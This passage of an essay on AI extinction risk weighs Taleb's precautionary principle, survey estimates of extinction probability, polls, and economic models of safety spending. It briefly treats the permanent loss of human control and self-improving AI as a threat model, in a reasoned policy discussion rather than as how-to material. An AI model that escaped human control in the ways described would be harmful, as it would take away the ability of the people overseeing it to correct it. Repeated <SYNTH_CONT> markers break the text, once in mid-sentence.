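One of the rule's two main conditions is that the possible harm must amount to ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works badly here, because repeated small risks of ruin add up to a large one. With a 1 percent risk each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

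The harm must also be able to spread through a whole system. When someone dies of COVID-19, the neighbours are in greater danger, unlike when someone drowns in a swimming pool. Taleb exempts nuclear power because an explosion at a small reactor in California would not affect Bogotá. He applies the rule to genetically modified crops because their genes could spread uncontrollably through the environment.

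AI could meet both conditions, but only in the worst cases. Extinction and the permanent loss of human control are ruin by definition, whereas civilisation might recover from an attack that killed millions of people. Harm could plausibly spread because software is easy to copy and a fault in one widely used model could affect everyone who relies on it.

Taleb was not persuaded. He told Walker that he saw no reason to stop AI, that a robot couldn't climb stairs, that people could shut down their computers, and that "We have bigger problems to worry about". Walker answered that few people who worry about AI see robotics as the obstacle. He argued that if AI could automate AI research, it could make itself more intelligent and then solve problems such as robotics. Taleb replied, "Okay, then let's see if it can do that". If it could, he said, people should worry and put constraints in place.

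Taleb wants to see the danger from AI before acting, which is hard to reconcile with what he says about other dangers. He told Ferriss that a lack of evidence that genetically modified crops are harmful is no reassurance, because there is also no evidence that they are harmless. On pandemics, he advised panicking early, while it was still easy to limit flights from Wuhan. A defender could say that genes and viruses are already known to multiply, and that a precautionary rule covering every imaginable process would forbid almost everything. But AI could take over research one task at a time, so there might be no obvious moment to start taking precautions.

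Taleb also exempts research. He opposes releasing modified crops into nature but not studying them in a laboratory, and he told Walker that people can't put constraints on research ahead of time. In Walker's scenario, however, the danger arises during the research, because the AI system improves itself before anyone releases it. Restricting release but not research works fairly well for crops, but it may give little protection against such a system.

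Some writers favour a milder form of precaution. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less likely a danger has to be before people take it seriously. For example, a measure that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a $10 trillion loss by more than 1 in 10,000. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) also supports the precautionary principle, but argues that extreme risks should not dominate the discussion. It recommends building institutions that reduce the harm AI already does and can deal with new dangers as people learn more about them.

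Precaution gives less guidance when every option is dangerous. Taleb was wary of the COVID-19 vaccines at first, but accepted them after about a billion doses had been given because he judged the disease much more dangerous. If advanced AI could help prevent a devastating pandemic, delaying it would also carry a risk. People would again need rough odds to compare the risk of delay with the risk of going ahead.

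## Whether AI catastrophe is given too little weight

Premise 3 is that people prepare for AI catastrophe less than its stated probability and size would justify. Writers who call a danger neglected may instead mean that people underestimate its probability or worry about it too little. Residents below an old dam may know the odds of a breach and talk about it constantly, yet never build an evacuation road. The council in the next valley may have built one even though hardly anyone there thinks about the danger. Since the premise is about preparation, evidence about beliefs and worries matters mainly as a possible explanation for why people prepare too little.

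### Expected loss

The case for preparing against an unlikely catastrophe usually starts from its expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by its size. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. A 0.1 percent chance is an expected loss of 8 million.

This calculation treats a 1 percent chance of 8 billion deaths as being as bad as 80 million certain deaths. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, because extinction also rules out every future generation. The calculation also doesn't show how much to spend on prevention, because the benefit of a measure depends on how much it lowers the probability. Lowering it from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, for example, saves 8 million lives in expectation.

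Some philosophers reject expected value when probabilities are tiny. Suppose a stranger offers to save a trillion trillion lives in exchange for a wallet, and the owner puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion. The expected gain is still a billion lives, so by expected value the owner should apparently hand it over. If the owner is more doubtful, the stranger can promise to save more lives. One remedy is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero, but any threshold is arbitrary, and a serious danger made up of many small ones could be ignored because each falls below it. The problem hardly arises at 1 percent or 0.1 percent, since engineers and insurers routinely deal with odds like these.

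Uncertainty about the probability itself causes more trouble. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, points out that no closely similar class of past events exists for estimating the odds of extinction through AI, so expected values deserve little or no confidence. If one analyst puts the probability at 10 percent and another at 0.001 percent, their expected losses in a population of 8 billion are 800 million and 80,000 lives. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 5 percent. The average would be almost the same if the second analyst had said one in a billion, because averaging with any very low estimate roughly halves the higher one.

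### Estimates of the probability

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people how likely various threats were to wipe out humanity by 2100. The group included 32 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions. Mandel also reports a survey of 912 college graduates, and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the median for experts on existential risk in general. The last column of the table shows each probability multiplied by 8 billion.

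| Group | Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected loss of life |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 30 million |
| College graduates | 2% | 160 million |
| AI experts | 3% | 240 million |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 380 million |

The highest median is more than twelve times the lowest. Still, superforecasters rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear technology, and AI experts' estimate for AI exceeded nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear technology by a similar factor. The public and the experts were also unusually close, whereas the public used to fear nuclear power when most experts considered it safe.

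A larger survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, gave somewhat higher figures. In it, 2,778 AI researchers answered several versions of a question about extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The median probability was 5 percent or more. DailyAI reported that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but there is now a record of how well people forecast AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about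 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the standard of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, found by its AI agents, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but had given such a result only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

Superforecasters also gave the lowest odds of extinction, 0.38 percent, but their record on AI progress is weak evidence that this figure is too low. Todd scored forecasts of capabilities and revenue, not harm, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Faster progress most directly affects the probability of Carlsmith's first step, that people can build dangerous systems at all. Raising that probability alone from 65 to 100 percent moves his result only from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. Faster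 progress could also make the later steps more likely by leaving less time for safety research, but Todd's scores don't measure that.

### Public concern

Polls measure concern more directly, though the best recent ones cover only the United States. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys with randomly recruited samples and finds more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

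Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 38 percent of respondents were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which seems fair. But someone can be very concerned about a danger they think is 1 percent likely, so the answers don't show how likely people think extinction is.

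A YouGov survey from October 2025 did ask about likelihood, and 53 percent of 1,770 adults said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the college graduates' median of 2 percent. The samples and dates differ, and the graduates had to give a number for a fixed period, while "somewhat likely" is vague. YouGov also surveys people who signed up for its panel, a method Roser avoided because it can badly distort results. Even allowing generously for all this, it would be difficult to argue that Americans aren't worried.

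Attention then surged in September 2026, which gives critics a reason to say that any neglect is over. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and news organisations around the world reported it. In an October poll, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

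The surge ended one kind of neglect, at least for a while, because far fewer people can now be unaware of the danger. But the Quinnipiac poll may have been taken near the peak of concern, and the YouGov figures show that fear was already widespread a year earlier without prompting much action. SmarterArticles makes a similar point about private life, describing people who read the warning and then opened a chatbot within the hour. This is less inconsistent than it looks, since one person giving up chatbots has no measurable effect on the risk of extinction. It is more useful to compare public concern with what governments and companies do.

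### Spending and insurance

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, used ordinary economics to estimate how much preparation would be justified. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that value could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

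Jones then built a model that varies these assumptions. For most combinations, it supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. The investment blog post *preventing the terminator scenario* shows how widely the results vary. In the main case, the best level of spending is about four times the US defence budget. Halving the assumed risk lowers it to 8.3 percent of GDP. It falls to 5.9 percent if the spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half, and rises to 29.5 percent if people value the lives of their children and grandchildren as well as their own.

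The weakest input is probably the effectiveness of the spending, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the probability of extinction. According to DT Next, Jones admitted that the question at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics. But the general conclusion doesn't depend on this one model. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. They prefer this approach to arguments from the welfare of distant generations, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today and so can't guide a democratic government.

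The conclusion also holds at a much lower probability. By the same valuation, removing the 0.38 percent risk estimated by the superforecasters is worth $38,000 per person. Spread over the years to 2100, that is about $500 a year for each American, or some $170 billion a year for the whole country. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk, the country could still justify spending about $17 billion a year.

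Actual spending on safety is harder to measure, partly because companies don't agree on what counts. The pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, converts Jones's range into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. (The post gives the range as 1 to 8 percent of GDP, but 8 percent would be about $2.3 trillion.) "OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so the title implies that spending is more than a thousand times too low, which would put it below $1.5 billion even at the top of the range. The post was written with AI help and is a weak basis for an exact figure, but a comparison with revenue also suggests that spending falls short of the range. Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. Spending all of it on safety would cover about a third of the $290 billion.

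Safety budgets don't include every form of preparation. In Jones's comparison with COVID-19, the cost was lost economic activity, so a country that deliberately slowed AI development would also be giving up economic output for safety. Americans seem open to this, since the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* is that they want to slow AI development but not stop it. But in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warn that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

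Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An insurer that adopts such a clause is taking the danger seriously, or at least admits that it can't price it. But the exclusion only moves the loss to the policyholder, who may go on using AI without cover. It is also little evidence of concern about extinction, for which no insurer could ever pay out, and better evidence of concern about smaller disasters, which insurers fear could hit many clients at once.

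### Rare events in description and experience

A common explanation for poor preparation is that people can't take rare events seriously. Lee and colleagues trace some black swans to misjudgement. By their definition, people treat such an event as impossible although it has a small probability, and expect the outcome to be better than it really is. Their main example is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008. They argue that only investors' perception of the bank's ability to absorb losses changed over those three days, not the ability itself.

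Yet the paper's own insurance example supports the opposite conclusion. A person faces a 1 percent risk of losing 1,000 and can avoid it by paying 15. The expected loss is only 10, but most people would pay. Under the theory that Lee and colleagues use, this makes sense only if people treat the 1 percent chance as though it were at least 1.5 percent, which means they give a rare loss too much weight.

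Psychologists explain both patterns by what they call the description–experience gap. In a typical experiment, some participants read the odds of a gamble, while others learn them by trying the gamble repeatedly. Those who read the odds often give a rare outcome more weight than its probability warrants, while those who learn from experience tend to give it too little, partly because many never encounter it. Someone who tries a gamble ten times has a 35 percent chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten, and a 90 percent chance of never seeing one that occurs one time in a hundred.

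Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people know of it only from descriptions. The experiments suggest that they should therefore give it too much weight, which fits the polls better than neglect does. But people do use AI, and almost every use ends harmlessly. In the YouGov survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Each of those uses resembles a trial in which the rare outcome did not appear, or a day on which Taleb's turkey was fed. Vivid warnings may therefore lead a person to give catastrophe more weight, while harmless everyday use may lead the same person to give it less. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, since they mostly involve small sums of money and odds that the experimenter knows.

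People can prepare poorly for a danger even when they judge it correctly. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and this would stop even a company whose leaders judged the risk perfectly from slowing down. Politicians also have little incentive to act, because success would look like nothing happening, as it did for Taleb's imaginary legislator with the cockpit doors.

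### Whether the danger is too likely, or overstated

If the highest estimates are right, "grey swan" may be too mild a term. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at roughly 50 percent, though he doesn't claim precision (*Media Monitor* 2026).

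A danger with a 10 percent probability is alarming but still unlikely, so "white swan" and "grey rhino" don't fit it well. They would suit Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate, which Shendruk lists as above 95 percent. Irving's figure falls between the categories and is harder to label. The label depends on whose estimate a writer uses, so AI catastrophe can be a grey swan to a typical AI researcher and a grey rhino to Yudkowsky. None of this weakens premise 3, because a higher probability calls for more preparation, whatever the danger is called.

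Critics who think the danger is overstated challenge the premise more directly. Shendruk calls such a probability "a hunch with a percent sign", because extinction through AI has never happened and forecasters have no data to calculate from. On this view, combining many hunches only produces another hunch. Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, looks for the source of the warnings in ideologies common in the technology industry.

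Shendruk is right that the numbers aren't measurements, and their spread is a good reason not to rely on any one of them. But a lack of data isn't evidence that the probability is close to zero, and a belief can be true even if an ideology made it popular. The present level of preparation would be excessive only if the danger were very small. Suppose that Americans spend $1.5 billion a year on safety, the upper limit in Impatient_Longtermist's title, and that this removes only a tenth of the risk. At $10 million per life, the spending would be wasteful only if the probability of extinction by 2100 were below about 1 in 3,000. The superforecasters' median is more than ten times higher. A critic can still reject this calculation by denying that spending lowers the risk at all, and the evidence on whether it does is poor.

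Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction benefits the industry and distracts people from harm that AI already does. The AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,600 reports of harm or near harm, including a self-driving car that struck a child and a deepfake fraud that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. The charge of self-interest fits some of the people who give warnings better than others. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, and Irving wants a pause in AI development, which would do little to help the companies. The claim about distraction is more plausible, because legislators and journalists have limited time, but Shendruk does not measure how much attention has shifted. Work on present harm and work on catastrophe also partly overlap, because investigators who trace how a fraudster misused a model, or why a car failed to stop, practise skills they would need after a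 much larger failure.
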